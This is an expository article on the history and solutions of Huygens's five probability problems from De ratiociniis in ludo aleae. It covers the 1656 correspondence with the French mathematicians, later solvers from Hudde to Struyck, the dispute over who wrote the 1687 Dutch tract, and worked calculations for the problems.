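# Huygens's five problems at the end of De ratiociniis in ludo aleae

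## The five problems and where they came from

Christiaan Huygens (1629–1695) was a Dutch mathematician, physicist and astronomer. In 1657 he published a short Latin treatise, *De ratiociniis in ludo aleae* ("On reckoning in games of chance"), the first printed work on the mathematics of probability. In it he proves fourteen propositions on dividing a stake fairly and betting on dice, and he ends with five problems for the reader. He printed the answers to three of the problems but did not show how to solve any of them.

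D. J. Korteweg points out in his history of the treatise, in volume XIV of Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes* (1920), that it was the only introduction to the calculation of chances for more than half a century. Anyone who wanted to learn the subject therefore came to these five exercises, and several of those who did went on to develop the theory of probability.

The task is much the same in each problem. Players put money into a game, and the winner takes the total, called the stake. To find each player's fair share, one counts cases, which are equally likely outcomes. Two dice give 36 cases, and three dice give 216. Huygens wants the result as a ratio of chances, meaning A's probability of winning compared with B's. If the ratio is 3 to 1, A wins three games in four on average, and A's fair share is 3/4 of the stake.

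### The problems as printed

Put into modern wording, the problems at the end of Huygens's *De ratiociniis in ludo aleae* are these.

| Problem | The game | Printed ratio of chances, A to B |
|---|---|---|
| I | A and B throw two dice. A wins by throwing a total of 6, B by throwing a total of 7. A throws once, then B twice, then A twice, and so on in turns of two until one of them wins. | 10355 to 12276 |
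| II | A, B and C have 12 tokens, 4 white and 8 black. They draw blindfold in the order A, B, C, A, B, C and so on. The first to draw a white token wins. | None |
| III | A draws 4 cards from a pack of 40, which has 10 cards of each suit. A bets B that the four will include one of each suit. | 1000 to 8139 |
| IV | A draws 7 tokens blindfold from 12, of which 4 are white and 8 black. A bets B that 3 of the seven will be white. | None |
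| V | A and B start with 12 tokens each and throw three dice. On a total of 11, A gives B a token. On a total of 14, B gives A a token. Whoever first holds all the tokens wins. | 244140625 to 282429536481 |

Converted to probabilities, the printed answers give A about 0.458 in Problem I, 0.109 in Problem III and 0.00086 in Problem V. The first game is therefore not far from even, and A wins the card bet in Problem III about once in nine tries. In Problem V, A has only about one chance in 1,158 of ending up with all the tokens. This is surprisingly small because A's disadvantage on each throw, though clear, does not look ruinous. A loses a token in 27 of the 216 cases and gains one in 15.

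Huygens left only Problems II and IV without answers, which is a little odd because both involve small numbers and neither is the hardest of the set. Both can also be read in more than one way, which caused a good deal of trouble later.

Translators also introduced errors. Leiden University's *Huygens' 14 propositions and 5 problems* (2003), a side-by-side compilation of eight versions of the text, identifies two that change the mathematics. In the English version of 1692, usually credited to John Arbuthnot, A pays a token in Problem V on a throw of 12 instead of 11. A total of 12 comes up in 25 cases, compared with 27 for 11, so the printed answer no longer fits the question. In William Browne's translation of 1714, A bets on three black tokens in Problem IV instead of three white. Only four of the twelve tokens are white, so any seven must include at least three black ones, and a bet on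 "at least three" could not lose.

### Paris and the letters of 1656

Huygens took care to acknowledge that others had started the subject before him. In 1654 the Chevalier de Méré, a well-known gambler who knew some mathematics, asked Blaise Pascal several questions about games, including how to divide the stake fairly when the players break off a game before anyone has won. Pascal and Pierre de Fermat worked out answers in letters to each other but did not publish them.

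The next summer Huygens, then 26, went to Paris with his brother and a cousin to finish his education. He stayed from mid-July to the end of November. He did not meet Pascal, Fermat, who lived in Toulouse, or Pierre de Carcavi, who had carried letters between the two. He did see Claude Mylon, a friend of Carcavi's, and the mathematician Gilles de Roberval, to whom de Méré had also brought his questions. From this Korteweg concludes that Huygens came home knowing what the French had asked but not how they had answered it.

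Huygens worked fast. By March 1656 he had told Frans van Schooten, his old mathematics teacher at Leiden, that he was preparing something on dice. On 20 April he sent van Schooten a nearly complete manuscript, probably lacking only the ninth proposition and the five problems.

Huygens next wanted to know whether his results agreed with the French ones. The letters are in his *Correspondence of Huygens Regarding Games of Chance*. On 18 April he sent Roberval a test question, which is also the last proposition of the treatise. Two players take turns throwing two dice. One needs a 7, and the other needs a 6 and throws first. Who has the advantage? Roberval did not reply. Huygens then tried Mylon, who wrongly concluded that the players' chances were equal. The question also reached Carcavi, who sent it to Fermat and forwarded Fermat's solution on 22 June. The player who needs the 6 has 30 chances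 to the other's 31. Huygens had the same figures in his manuscript.

Fermat had also enclosed some new questions, and two of them became Problems I and III. He began by changing the order of the throws in Huygens's own game, so that A throws once and the players then take two throws each, and he gave the answer, 10355 to 12276. A second variation had A throwing twice and B three times in every round. Then came questions about cards, for which he gave no answers:

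- Three players draw in turn from a full pack of 52 until one of them gets a heart.
- A player draws four cards from 40 and bets on having one of each suit.
- A player at piquet, a game that used 36 cards, bets on finding three aces among his first twelve.

Huygens told Mylon that he had found the method for all of these on the afternoon the letter came, though he had not bothered to finish every calculation. In his reply to Carcavi of 6 July, he works through Problem I step by step and arrives at Fermat's numbers. He gives the ratio 1000 to 8139 for the four cards of different suits, but shows no working.

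In the same reply, Huygens wrongly corrected Fermat on the second dice variation. Fermat had given the ratio of A's chance to B's as 72360 to 87451, and Huygens thought the numbers should be reversed. A wins a round with probability 335/1296. B can win it only if A misses twice, so B's probability is 961/1296 × 91/216. The ratio of these probabilities is 72360 to 87451, as Fermat had said.

Problem V came from Pascal. Carcavi sent it to Huygens in a letter of 28 September 1656, remarking that Pascal thought it incomparably harder than the others and had doubted whether Fermat could solve it. Fermat had replied at once that the favoured player could bet 1156 to 1 but not 1157 to 1. Carcavi also copied out Pascal's exact figures, so Huygens had the answer before he began. He still derived it himself, using a general rule that covers other dice totals and other lengths of game. On 12 October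 he sent back the ratio in its lowest terms, the same two numbers he later printed. Pascal had described a contest for points, which the treatise changed to a game in which the players exchange tokens.

Nobody credits the remaining two, Problems II and IV, to the French, but they closely resemble Fermat's card questions. In a note accompanying the letter of 6 July, Huygens restated the piquet bet as a blindfold draw of 12 pebbles from 36, of which 4 are white and 32 black, with three white ones needed to win. Problem IV is the same question with smaller numbers. Problem II looks like the game of hearts with white tokens for hearts and 12 objects in place of 52. Huygens probably reduced the numbers in Fermat's questions so that readers could handle them.

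### The printing, and the missing methods

Van Schooten was preparing a large collection of mathematical exercises, *Exercitationum mathematicarum libri quinque*, and wanted to include Huygens's treatise. Huygens had written it in Dutch because he lacked the Latin terms. He later found several of them and offered to translate the treatise, but van Schooten did the translation himself, and Huygens was not altogether happy with it. In March 1657 Huygens received the Latin text from van Schooten for final changes. According to the biographical page *Christiaan Huygens*, he added the exercises at this point.

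The Latin edition was printed in August or September 1657. The Dutch text, *Van Rekeningh in Spelen van Geluck*, appeared in 1660, again in van Schooten's collection, and the same bookseller also issued it as a separate book that year.

In a letter to van Schooten of 27 April 1657, which serves as the treatise's preface, Huygens gave two reasons for leaving out the methods. Setting out the reasoning properly would have taken him too much work, and he thought it useful to leave his readers, if he had any, something to find for exercise and to pass the time.

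The first reason is plausible. Huygens had already told Carcavi that he lacked the patience to finish the long calculations some of Fermat's questions required. He solved every problem by repeatedly applying one rule for the value of a chance, that is, the sum a player's position in a game is worth. Korteweg observes that he kept to this rule even where counting the favourable and unfavourable arrangements directly would have been far quicker. For the piquet bet, this meant working back through the hand one card at a time, and a full written solution would have taken pages.

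Huygens had answered problems I, III and V in his letters of 1656, before he set them as exercises, and the French had answered I and V before him. Writers still sometimes call the five problems unsolved. The French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort encouraged this idea in the *Avertissement*, or foreword, to the 1713 edition of his book on games of chance, where he counted Huygens's problems among those that had gone many years without a solution. This was nearly true of printed solutions.

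It is not clear whether Huygens had solved either Problem II or Problem IV before he printed it. The earliest solutions in his hand are in his *Appendix II*, notes that date from 1665. He went back to Problem V in 1676, probably because a friend named Dierkens had tried one of the exercises without complete success. All of this work stayed in manuscript until the *Oeuvres complètes*. The Spanish history *Historia de la Probabilidad y la Estadística (IV)* reports that no full solution of Problem III by Huygens has turned up, only the answer in the letter of July 1656.

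### Who took the problems up

The order of publication does not show the order in which people did the work. Jacob Bernoulli of Basel died in 1705, eight years before his book came out. According to journal notices that Montmort described in the preface to his *Essay d'Analyse sur les Jeux de Hazard* (1708), the book would contain solutions to all five problems. Montmort had not seen the book. In November 1710 he told Jacob's brother Johann that he had solved the problems five or six years earlier and had published his old solutions without checking them.

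The five problems appear in both editions of Montmort's work. According to the 1708 preface, they are in the third part of that edition. Johann Bernoulli reviewed them critically in March 1710, in the *Letters Exchanged Between M. Jean Bernoulli and M. de Montmort*. In the 1713 edition they are in the fourth part, with added remarks, one of which credits the Bernoullis with a much shorter method of solving Problem V. Montmort's numbering swaps Huygens's third and fourth problems.

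With the help of Korteweg's notes to Huygens's treatise, which name the solvers of each problem, one can put the main attempts in order of date:

- **1665:** Johan Hudde, later burgomaster of Amsterdam, sent Huygens solutions of II and IV. He had picked the two without printed answers in order to see whether his results agreed with the author's, as he recalled in a letter in Huygens's *Oeuvres complètes. Tome V. Correspondance 1664-1665*. They did not agree, because the two men had read the questions differently.
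- **1687:** An anonymous Dutch tract, once attributed to the philosopher Spinoza, gave a solution of I.
- **1708:** Montmort solved all five in the first edition of his book.
- **1711:** Abraham de Moivre, a French mathematician living in London, treated II, IV and V in *De mensura sortis* ("On the measurement of chance"). It belongs to the *Philosophical Transactions* for 1711, though by Montmort's account it came out only in 1712.
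- **1713:** Montmort printed his five solutions again, with the new remarks, in the second edition, *Essai d'Analyse sur les Jeux de Hazard*.
- **1713:** Jacob Bernoulli's *Ars Conjectandi* ("The Art of Conjecturing") came out after his death. Its first part reprints the whole of Huygens's treatise with Bernoulli's notes, including solutions of all five problems.
- **1716:** Nicolaas Struyck, a Dutch mathematician, solved all five.

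## The value of a chance, and the first problem

Huygens valued chances without defining probability. His rule uses the idea of a fair game, one whose terms favour no player. A chance is worth the amount that would buy a player the same chance in a fair game.

To explain the value of a chance, Huygens imagines someone who hides three coins in one hand and seven in the other and lets a player choose a hand. He values the offer at five coins, because a player with five coins can use them to enter a fair game that ends with three coins or seven, each equally likely.

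### From fair games to averages

Proposition I generalizes the example to any two amounts, a and b. Equal chances of getting either are worth (a + b)/2. To prove this, Huygens calls the unknown value x. Two players put in x each and play a game that either is equally likely to win. They agree that the winner will take the stake of 2x and give a to the loser. Both play on the same terms, so the game is fair. The loser ends up with a and the winner with 2x − a. If 2x − a equals b, each player has equal chances of a and b, and x = (a + b)/2. In the coin example, each player puts in five, and the winner gives the loser three and keeps seven.

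Proposition II does the same for three equally likely sums. Proposition III allows unequal numbers of cases. A chance with p cases of getting a and q cases of getting b is worth (pa + qb)/(p + q), which is the modern expected value for a game with two possible payoffs.

The proof of Proposition III needs more players, p + q in all. Each puts in x, and each is equally likely to win everything. The first player agrees with each of q others that if either of the two wins the game, the winner will give the other b. She makes the same agreement with each of the remaining p − 1 players, but for the sum a. She then has q cases of getting b and p − 1 cases of getting a. In the one case where she wins herself, she keeps (p + q)x − qb − (p − 1)a. Huygens sets this equal to a, which gives her the pth case of getting a, and solves for x.

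His numerical example is a gamble with three chances of getting 13 and two chances of getting 8, which is worth 11. Five players put in 11 each. If the first player wins the 55, she owes 8 to each of two players and 13 to each of the other two, and keeps 13.

Pascal had the same rule. Carcavi reported it in his letter of 28 September 1656, with an example in which ten chances win three pistoles (gold coins) each, two win four each, and three lose three pistoles each. But Carcavi garbled the rule, writing that one should add up the sums and divide by the number of chances. In his reply, Huygens politely blamed Carcavi's haste and restored the missing step, which is to multiply each sum by the number of chances that yield it before adding. Carcavi's example then comes to (30 + 8 − 9)/15, or a little under two pistoles.

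### Are the proofs sound?

*Christiaan Huygens' non-probabilistic approach to a calculus of games of chance* (1996), an article in the Dutch journal *De Zeventiende Eeuw*, claims that the proofs of Propositions II and III are wrong and that nobody had noticed in some 340 years. It does not dispute Proposition I. It objects to the side agreements that Huygens uses once there are more than two players.

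According to the objection, players who all put in the same amount should have the same prospects in a fair game. If the first player has p chances of a and q chances of b, so should everyone else, and every pair of players should have an agreement, including pairs that leave out the first player. But this cannot be arranged. The article's counterexample has two chances of a and one of b, with a larger than b. When the third player wins, he should keep a and pay b to each of the others, for a total of a + 2b, but the players put in 2a + b.

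The arithmetic is right, but Huygens doesn't require this. In his text only the first player makes agreements, and only she needs to end up with the chances he is valuing. The others need only fair terms, which is a weaker condition. Suppose a is 6 and b is 3, so the value is 5 and the three players stake 15 in total. If they make only the agreements Huygens describes, the money is paid out as follows.

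| Winner of the game | First player ends with | Second player ends with | Third player ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Second player | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| Third player | 3 | 0 | 12 |
| Total over the three cases | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The first player has her two chances of 6 and one of 3. The others have different prospects, but nobody has an advantage.

The proof still has a gap, though a smaller one. Judging the game fair by comparing the column totals uses the averaging rule that Huygens is trying to prove. He can avoid this circularity by arguing from symmetry. The original game treats all three players alike, and each side agreement treats its two parties alike, since they are equally likely to win and would pay the same sum. He must then assume that a combination of fair arrangements is also fair, which is reasonable, but he does not state it. He says only that the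 game is evidently fair because it wrongs no one's interests.

Korteweg, introducing the treatise in Huygens's collected works, considered the fair game a proper foundation. He compared it to the postulates with which Archimedes began his works on applied mathematics, and called it a model of clarity. Struyck, in *Uytreekening der Kansen in het Speelen, door de Arithmetica en Algebra* (1716), instead assumed that players should divide the stake in the ratio of their chances of winning. This is quicker, but it takes for granted much of what Huygens wanted to prove.

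The 1996 article also argues, independently of the alleged mistake, that Huygens was working out fair shares of money, in a tradition much older than any measure of probability. A manuscript of 1400 already gives the correct division of the stakes in an interrupted game where one player needs one more win and the other needs two. The article also proposes a model for the five unsolved exercises. In 1608 the German reckoning-master Peter Roth ended a book with some 70 algebra problems and no solutions, so that readers who wanted the method would have to pay him for lessons. The parallel is interesting but weak, since Huygens seems to have added his exercises at the last minute.

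In his preface of 1657, Huygens writes that the French had hidden their methods and that he could not tell whether they began from the same first principle. The article calls this a very distorted account, because he had Carcavi's letter. That is rather harsh, since Carcavi had sent him Pascal's rule without Pascal's reasons for it, and Huygens could honestly say that he did not know the reasons.

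### Games that might never end

Carcavi had also written that Pascal did not see how to apply the rule to an interrupted game. Huygens answered that it covered such games completely, and much of the treatise shows how. Suppose one player needs one more point and the other needs two. If the first player wins the next point, he takes the whole stake. If he loses it, the two are level and he is entitled to half. He therefore has equal chances of 1 and 1/2, worth 3/4 of the stake. Huygens uses this result to get the value when the players need one point and three, then two and three, and so on. This method is backward calculation, which finds the value of a position from the values of the positions that can follow it.

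The method seems to need a last position to start from, but a dice game in which the players take turns until someone succeeds has none. Huygens deals with this in Proposition XIV, his test question for the French. One player needs a 7, and the other, who throws first, needs a 6. Let the stake be 1. Let x be the value of the game to the player who needs 7 when his opponent is about to throw, and y its value to him when it is his own turn.

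The opponent has 5 cases out of 36 that win and 31 that pass the dice on, so x = 31y/36. On his own turn the player has 6 cases that win the stake and 30 that pass the dice back and return him to the starting position, worth x, so y = (6 + 30x)/36. Substituting this into the first equation gives 366x = 186, so x = 31/61, and the ratio is 31 to 30 in his favour.

Because the game can return to the same position, the same unknown appears on both sides of a simple equation, which gives its value even though play has no fixed end. This leaves out no probability, since the chance that both players keep failing shrinks towards zero as play goes on.

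Without the equation it was easy to go wrong, as Mylon did when he answered that the chances were equal. He multiplied two ratios. When both players need a 7, the one who throws first has an advantage of 6 to 5. Needing a 6 when the opponent needs a 7 is a disadvantage of 5 to 6. The product of these ratios is 1. Huygens told him that the ratios could not be combined in this way. The advantage of throwing first depends on how often the first player misses. A player who needs a 6 misses in 31 cases out of 36, so the advantage is 36 to 31, and the ratio of the first player's chances to the second's is 5/6 times 36/31, or 30/31.

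### Problem I, step by step

In Problem I, A again needs a 6 and B a 7, but A throws once, then B twice, then A twice, and so on. After A's opening throw, B's two throws and the first of A's next two, the game is back at its starting position, because A has one throw left before B gets two.

In his letter to Carcavi of 6 July 1656, Huygens calls A's share at the start x and works backwards from the point where that share is x again. With the stake set to 1, his steps are as follows:

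| Who is about to throw | What can happen | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| A, first of two throws | 5 cases win; 31 lead back to the start, worth x | (5 + 31x)/36 |
| B, second of two throws | 6 cases lose for A; 30 lead to the row above | (150 + 930x)/1296 |
| B, first of two throws | 6 cases lose for A; 30 lead to the row above | (4500 + 27900x)/46656 |
| A, opening throw | 5 cases win; 31 lead to the row above | (372780 + 864900x)/1679616 |

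The last value must equal x. Written in one line, the equation is

x = 5/36 + (31/36) × (30/36)² × (5 + 31x)/36.

This gives 814716x = 372780. Dividing both numbers by 36 gives x = 10355/22631, which leaves 12276/22631 for B, matching the printed answer. In Proposition XIV, where the players alternate single throws, the player who needs the 6 has a probability of about 0.492 of winning. In Problem I this falls to 0.458 because A opens with only one throw and B then takes two.

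The anonymous Dutch tract of 1687, *Reeckening van kanssen* ("Calculation of chances"), splits the problem in two, citing Descartes's advice to divide a difficulty into parts. Richard Pulskamp translated the passage under Spinoza's name as *Solution to the First Problem of Huygens*. The tract first leaves out A's opening throw and considers a game in which B starts and each player always has two throws. B's chance of succeeding within two throws is 11/36, and A's is 335/1296. As in Proposition XIV, x is A's share when B is about to start a turn, and y is A's share when A is. The equations x = 25y/36 and y = (335 + 961x)/1296 give A a share of 8375/22631 in this game. When the opening throw is restored, A has 5 chances of winning the whole stake and 31 chances of entering the game just solved, and the average is again 10355/22631.

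Struyck solves the problem without an equation. A's opening throw is worth 5/36, which leaves 31/36 for the players to divide. From then on they take double turns, and their chances of winning are in the same ratio in every round. Struyck works out this ratio for one round and divides the remainder accordingly. The ratio of B's chances to A's is 14256 to 8375, as in the tract, so B's share is 31/36 × 14256/22631, or 12276/22631. This is probably the easiest solution to follow, and it shows why the shares have definite values even though play has no fixed end.

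Jacob Bernoulli preferred to add up infinitely many shares. Isaac Todhunter (1865), in *A History of the Mathematical Theory of Probability*, considers this perhaps the most valuable part of Bernoulli's commentary on Huygens and explains it with Proposition XIV. The method starts with an endless line of players who get one throw each. Those in odd places need a 6 and those in even places a 7. The first player's share is 5/36. The second player wins only if the first misses, so the second share is 31/36 × 6/36, and the third is 31/36 × 30/36 × 5/36. If one person takes all the odd places, that person's shares form a geometric series with ratio 930/1296 and sum 30/61.

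The method also works for Problem I, where the order of throws repeats in blocks of four: A, B, B, A. A's two throws in the first block are together worth 372780/1679616, and each later block is worth 864900/1679616 of the one before it. The sum is 10355/22631, and the same numbers appear in Huygens's last equation.

### Bernoulli's growing turns

Bernoulli had already found games that need a series. He set readers two problems in *Problème proposé par M. Bernoulli*, published in the *Journal des Sçavans* in August 1685. In both, players A and B throw a die until one of them gets a chosen number. In the first, A throws once, B once, A twice, B twice, A three times, B three times, and so on. In the second, A throws once, B twice, A three times, B four times, and so on.

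Huygens's equation does not help here. The turns keep getting longer, so no position recurs, and x never appears a second time in the equation.

Nobody sent in a solution. Bernoulli published his own in May 1690, in *Quæstiones nonnullae de usuris, cum solutione problematis de sorte alearum*, an article mostly about interest. He gives A's share in the first game as

1 − 5/6 + (5/6)² − (5/6)⁴ + (5/6)⁶ − (5/6)⁹ + …

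Each successive pair of terms in the series is the probability that A wins during one turn. The probability that nobody has succeeded after n throws is (5/6)ⁿ. A's second turn begins after two throws and ends after four, so the probability that A wins during it is (5/6)² − (5/6)⁴. The third turn begins after six throws and ends after nine. For the second game, the same reasoning gives 1 − 5/6 + (5/6)³ − (5/6)⁶ + (5/6)¹⁰ − (5/6)¹⁵ and so on.

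Neither series has a neat closed form, but both are easy to sum numerically. Pulskamp (2002), in *Two problems of Jakob Bernoulli*, confirmed the odds as 59679 to 40321 in the first game and 52392 to 47608 in the second. Going first helps A much less in the second game, where each of B's turns is one throw longer than A's preceding turn. Leibniz published a solution a month after Bernoulli. In a passage translated as *Calculation of Chances*, Struyck later solved both problems by imagining a new player for every turn, much as Bernoulli had done for every throw.

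### Who wrote the tract of 1687?

The *Reeckening van kanssen* came out in The Hague in a small, anonymous book printed by Levyn van Dyck, together with a treatise on the mathematics of the rainbow. Baruch Spinoza had died ten years earlier, and the editors of his posthumous works mentioned a treatise on the rainbow that they could not find and thought he had probably burnt.

The book was attributed to Spinoza mainly because he was said to have written a treatise on the rainbow, which had been lost. Around 1860 the Amsterdam bookseller Frederik Muller found a copy of the rainbow treatise and took it for the lost work, and Johannes van Vloten printed it in an edition of Spinoza in 1862. J. P. N. Land and D. Bierens de Haan later found that the calculation of chances belonged to the same volume, and credited Spinoza with it too. They could also point to a letter of 1666 in which Spinoza discusses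 a simple question about chances with Johan van der Meer. But no early source mentions a work by Spinoza on games of chance.

J. J. V. M. de Vet at first accepted the attribution to Spinoza and then became its chief opponent. De Vet (1983), in *Was Spinoza de auteur van "Stelkonstige reeckening van den regenboog"*, relied mainly on a review of the book that the Rotterdam schoolmaster Pieter Rabus printed in his journal in 1693. According to Rabus, a gentleman had published the book for a son who was then learning mathematics at Leiden, and the author was willing to hear readers' opinions. Spinoza had no children and had been dead for sixteen years. The rainbow treatise also refers to the mathematician René François de Sluse as dead, and he died in 1685, eight years after Spinoza.

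De Vet's candidate was Salomon Dierquens (also spelled Dierkens), a judge in The Hague and the friend who had tried one of Huygens's exercises in 1676. He had a son who enrolled at Leiden in 1686. In *S. Dierquens à Christiaan Huygens*, a letter of 5 September 1676, he sends Huygens a proof of Descartes's rule for the rainbow that he had received from Leiden, and points out two serious mistakes in it. He adds his own work on the subject and a solution to one of Huygens's questions ("une de vos questions"), which he had not previously answered to Huygens's full satisfaction. According to the book's preface, its contents had lain in a corner for more than ten years, which would fit papers written in 1676.

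The letter fits well with Dierquens having written the book, but does not prove it. He does not name the question he had solved. Korteweg connects his efforts that year with Problem V and with a dice game called quinquenove, whereas the Spinoza scholar Michael John Petry describes a calculation resembling Problem I. The faulty proof came from someone else, so Dierquens was not the only person in Holland working on Descartes's rule.

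Petry (2005), in *Algebra, chances and the rainbow*, a chapter of *Spinoza to the Letter*, defends Spinoza's authorship of both texts. Petry thinks they suit Spinoza's interests between 1663 and 1665, and explains the awkward details by supposing that an editor, van der Meer, prepared the papers for his own son. Father and son both died in October 1686, and on Petry's account the widow had the book printed as a memorial. The remark about de Sluse would then be the editor's. Petry dismisses much of Rabus's review as padding by a hurried journalist who copied out Huygens's problem as though the book's author had written it. He also notes that the book is not listed in the catalogues of the Dierquens family library or of Huygens's library. Petry finds the evidence for Spinoza overwhelming but concedes that it is circumstantial.

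The reconstruction is clever, but it relies on many assumptions. Van der Meer's son was only eleven, and no document shows that his father owned such papers or that his mother sent them to a printer. De Vet, whose reply appears in the same book as Petry's chapter, compares the story to a historical novel. Rabus may have been careless about optics and still have known whether the author was alive.

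De Vet then goes further than his evidence allows. A copy of the book in Paris has a dedication to a Mr de Ruijter, in handwriting strikingly like that of Dierquens. De Vet argues that only the author would have written such a dedication, and considers the matter settled. But a friend giving copies away could have written one too. Petry had also seen the resemblance to Dierquens's hand, but found the writing similar to that of a Leiden notary's clerk as well. Dierquens is much more likely to be the author than Spinoza, but nobody has yet found a document that names him.

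## Drawing tokens and cards: the second, third and fourth problems

In 1665 Hudde sent Huygens his solutions of Problems II and IV, having already reached the printed answers to the other three. On 4 April Huygens told him that both solutions were wrong, and added that he was sure of his own figures. In Problem II, where three players draw tokens until one gets a white one, Hudde had put their chances at 232 to 159 to 104, and Huygens put them at 9 to 6 to 4. In Problem IV, the bet on drawing three white tokens among seven, Hudde had 14 to 19 and Huygens 35 to 64.

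Pulskamp has translated the letters as *Correspondence of Huygens and Hudde Regarding Games of Chance* (2009). Hudde answered the next day. He had rechecked his calculations that evening and found no mistake, and since Huygens was so certain, Hudde began to wonder whether the questions could be read in two ways. In Problem II, Huygens's numbers are right if a player who draws a black token puts it back, so that there are always twelve to draw from. Hudde had assumed that the players keep what they draw, as people did in Hoorn and Friesland when they drew beans to elect magistrates. In Problem IV, Huygens's numbers are right if A needs exactly three white tokens. Hudde had let A win with four as well, because anyone who has four white tokens also has three. He thought his own readings were perhaps more natural.

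On 10 April Huygens agreed that they had both calculated well. On 29 June Hudde wrote that he had found a mistake in his answer to Problem II, where he had misread a badly formed *o* in his own working as an *a*. The correct numbers were 231, 159 and 105, or 77 to 53 to 35. He pointed out that Huygens had approved the wrong numbers. By then the two men were arguing mainly about a coin-tossing game that Huygens had proposed.

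### Problem II in three readings

With replacement, the game can go on for ever, but it keeps returning to the same position. Huygens uses this in his notes of 1665. Let the stake be 1, and let x, y and z be the shares of A, B and C at the start. If A draws a black token, he goes to the back of the queue and is now where C was. B takes A's old place, and C takes B's. This gives three equations:

x = (4 + 8z)/12, y = 8x/12, z = 8y/12

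The last two equations give y = 2x/3 and z = 4x/9. Substituting for z in the first equation gives x = 1/3 + 8x/27, so x = 9/19, and the shares of B and C are 6/19 and 4/19. Struyck reaches this result faster by comparing the shares in a single round, as he did in Problem I. These are 1/3, 2/9 and 4/27, so the stake divides as 9 to 6 to 4. Pulskamp (2009), in *Solution to Huygen's Second Exercise*, sums an infinite series for each player and gets the same shares.

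If the players keep the tokens they draw, someone must win by the ninth draw, since only eight are black. One way to find the shares is to imagine all twelve tokens laid out in the order the players would draw them. The four white tokens can occupy C(12, 4) = 495 sets of places, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n when order does not matter. If the first white token is in the first place, the other three can be anywhere in the remaining eleven, which gives C(11, 3) = 165 cases. If it is in the second place, there are C(10, 3) = 120 cases, and so on.

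| Round | Cases in which A wins | Cases in which B wins | Cases in which C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 165 | 120 | 84 |
| Second | 56 | 35 | 20 |
| Third | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Total out of 495 | 231 | 159 | 105 |

These are Hudde's corrected numbers. He had given A one case too many and C one too few, possibly because he misread a letter. C's only case in the third round is the one in which all eight black tokens come out first. Huygens wrote *a* for the whole stake. If Hudde did the same and used *o* for nothing, misreading *o* as *a* at the ninth draw would have given A the whole stake instead of nothing, raising A's share by 1/495. Hudde found C's share by subtracting the other two from the whole, so it would have fallen by the same amount.

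According to Basulto Santos and Pérez Hidalgo, in *La resolución de Montmort (1708,1713) de los cinco problemas propuestos por Huygens*, Jacob Bernoulli distinguished three readings, and in the last each player draws without replacement from a separate stock of twelve tokens. The probability that a given player has drawn only black tokens is 330/495 after one draw, 210/495 after two, 126/495 after three, and so on down to 1/495 after eight. For A to win in the second round, all three players must draw black in the first, and A must then draw one of the four white tokens among his remaining eleven. This has probability (330/495)³ × 4/11, or about 0.108. Adding up all the rounds gives A, B and C chances in the ratio 6476548 to 4231370 to 2768457.

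| Reading | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| With replacement (Huygens) | 0.474 | 0.316 | 0.211 |
| Without replacement, common stock (Hudde) | 0.467 | 0.321 | 0.212 |
| Without replacement, separate stocks (Bernoulli) | 0.481 | 0.314 | 0.205 |

The differences between the readings are small, and A does best in all of them because he draws first. With a common stock, each black token that A removes improves the odds for the players after him, so B has 4 chances in 11 on his first draw and C has 4 in 10. With separate stocks, a black token improves only the later chances of the player who drew it. All three players have the same chance of success in any given round, but that chance rises from round to round, which increases the advantage of drawing first.

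### Fermat's game of hearts

Basulto Santos and Pérez Hidalgo credit Problem II with introducing into probability theory the distinction between drawing with and without replacement. This claim is fair if they mean the first explicit discussion, but Huygens had already solved a game without replacement in 1656, when he answered Fermat's question about three players drawing for the first heart.

In his reply of 6 July, Huygens starts from the latest point at which the game can end. The pack has 39 cards that are not hearts. If the players draw all of these first, A takes the fortieth card and must win. Huygens then steps back one card at a time to find what the game is worth to A:

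- **C is about to take the 39th card.** Of the 14 cards left, 13 are hearts and lose the game for A. The other one leads to a certain win for A, so his position is worth 1/14.
- **B is about to take the 38th card.** There are 13 hearts, which lose for A, and two other cards, which lead to the position worth 1/14. The value is 2/15 × 1/14, or 1/105.
- **A is about to take the 37th card.** Now the 13 hearts win for A, and three cards lead to the position worth 1/105. The value is (13 + 3/105)/16, or 1368/1680.

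Huygens stopped here, 36 steps short of A's first card. In a note to his translation, Pulskamp gives the final values as about 0.431 for A, 0.325 for B and 0.244 for C.

The players in this game do not put cards back. Problem II is probably a smaller version of it, and if so, Hudde had good reason to think that the players keep their tokens. It is not clear why Huygens read his own question differently in 1665. He may have been thinking of the equations he used for the dice game in Proposition XIV, just before the exercises. Those equations work only if the game can return to an earlier position.

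### Four cards of different suits

When Fermat sent Huygens his questions about cards, he remarked that here "the method changes". He did not explain what he meant, but in 1654 he had divided the stakes of an interrupted game by listing all the ways it could have continued and counting those that favoured each player. For cards, this means counting combinations. Huygens kept to backward calculation, as he did with dice.

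Problem III is a good place to compare the two, because Struyck solves it both ways. A needs one card of each suit. To count the winning hands, Struyck notes that there are ten choices for the heart, ten for the diamond, ten for the club and ten for the spade, or 10⁴ = 10000 hands. The number of possible hands is

C(40, 4) = (40 × 39 × 38 × 37)/(1 × 2 × 3 × 4) = 91390

A's probability of winning is therefore 10000/91390, or 1000/9139, which agrees with the printed answer.

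Struyck works backward, supposing that A draws the cards one after another and already has three of different suits. Of the 37 cards left, ten belong to the missing suit, so the bet is worth 10/37. If A has two cards of different suits, 20 of the remaining 38 belong to the missing suits, so the bet is worth 20/38 × 10/37, or 100/703. If A has one card, 30 of the remaining 39 belong to the missing suits, and the bet is worth 30/39 × 100/703, or 1000/9139. Any first card will do, so this is also the value at the start.

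Huygens probably found his answer in much this way. The backward calculation is no harder than counting here, because one wrong card loses the bet, so only one position after each card still has any value.

Montmort solves Problem III with a general rule for drawing tokens of several colours. One multiplies the numbers of ways to choose the required tokens of each colour, then divides this product, the number of favourable selections, by the number of all possible selections. Basulto Santos and Pérez Hidalgo quote two of his other examples. The odds against drawing thirteen cards of a single suit from a pack of 52 are 158753389899 to 1. A player who draws ten cards from 40 has about one chance in 808 of getting one of each rank from ace to ten.

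### Three white tokens among seven

The saving is much greater in Problem IV, where A draws seven tokens from four white and eight black. Montmort avoided Hudde's difficulty by restating the bet as drawing three white tokens and four black. A can choose three of the white tokens in C(4, 3) = 4 ways and four of the black in C(8, 4) = 70 ways, so 280 of the C(12, 7) = 792 possible selections win. A's probability of winning is therefore 35/99, and the ratio of A's chances to B's is 35 to 64, as Huygens had found.

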